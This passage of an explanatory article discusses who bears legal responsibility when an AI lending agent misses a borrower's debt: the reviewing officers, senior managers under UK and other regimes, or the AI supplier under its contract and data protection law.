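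That reply is convincing only if the officer can overrule the system. Data protection law supports the same condition for loans to individuals. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO's view that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. A lender that gives its reviewers no time to assess the output may therefore lose the legal benefit of human review.

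A fair rule would hold the officer responsible for what she could have found in the time she had, and her managers responsible for how much time they gave her. If she had half a day and the full accounts, she should have found the note, but if she had 40 minutes, much of the fault lies with whoever set the workload. Banks could make it easier to establish who was at fault by letting reviewers record what they did not check and by protecting them when they refuse to sign. The Earnest settlement includes a more modest protection, requiring that anyone at the company be able to report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions.

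The UK can hold the people who set the workload accountable. Under its senior managers regime, a bank must name the senior person responsible for each important part of its business. Regulators can act against that person if the bank breaks a rule in their area and the person failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at the Financial Conduct Authority, said the authority will apply the regime to agentic AI, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

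The furniture maker's failure alone wouldn't make a senior manager liable, since banks are allowed to make loans that lose money. Regulators would need to find a failure of control. They might ask whether anyone had tested how often the agent misses debts, whether the bank knew what share of the agent's errors its reviewers catch, and what the senior manager did when staff complained about their workload. If she had commissioned those tests and acted on the results, she would have a good defence even though the bank lost $6 million.

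In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier properly during a computer migration in 2018. The migration went wrong and locked customers out of their accounts. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepted an AI company's accuracy figures without testing them on the bank's own loans would be taking a similar risk.

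Australia and Hong Kong also require banks to identify the senior people responsible for particular areas, and Singapore has guidelines to the same effect. The Straits Times reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore expects boards and senior management to review AI risks regularly and set up clear internal reporting of AI incidents. The United States has no equivalent requirement to name responsible managers in advance, though its regulators can fine individual bankers or ban them from the industry.

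### What the supplier pays for

The furniture maker's bank will probably recover little of its $6 million loss from the company that supplied the AI. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the bank pays $400,000 a year, a cap at that level would limit recovery to less than 7% of the loss. The bank would also have to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is difficult because AI suppliers' contracts tend to state that output may be wrong and that the customer must check it.

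Contracts more often make the AI supplier liable for losses it can control than for credit losses. Examples include losses from copyright claims against its model or from a breach of its own systems that exposes client data. A large bank may negotiate a higher cap on the supplier's liability. But a supplier that charges $400,000 can't sensibly insure every $10 million loan its software is used on, and it knows much less than the bank about the borrower. It is generally reasonable for the bank to bear the credit loss, because it chose to lend and earns the interest. The bank may benefit more from access to logs, notice of model changes and help reconstructing mistakes than from a slightly higher cap.

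A bank and its supplier can agree by contract who pays for a mistake, but the bank still has its duties to borrowers and regulators. The same principle is in the MAS guidelines. In Massachusetts, Earnest may hire an outside firm to review its compliance, but Earnest remains fully responsible for complying.

Some suppliers also owe duties directly to borrowers. The court applied the rules on automated decisions to two suppliers, SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, even though neither refused the customer itself. Those rules could also apply to a firm whose agent scores loan applicants for many banks. They are less likely to apply to a company that only provides the underlying language model and does not assess applicants.

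According to Legal 500, some AI developers have told the ICO that they are responsible only for building, maintaining and securing their systems, and that others are responsible for what happens afterwards. The ICO, however, considers that whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls may share legal responsibility for how it uses personal data. A supplier that decides which of the nurse's records its agent opens could therefore be accountable to her as well.

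Nobody can be sure how courts will divide responsibility for an agent, because the SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and Earnest cases all concerned scoring models and fixed rules. Investigators there could at least ask which factors went into a score. To investigate the furniture maker's memo, they would have to establish which pages the agent opened, whether it reached the note about the $7 million, and who decided that nobody needed to check.
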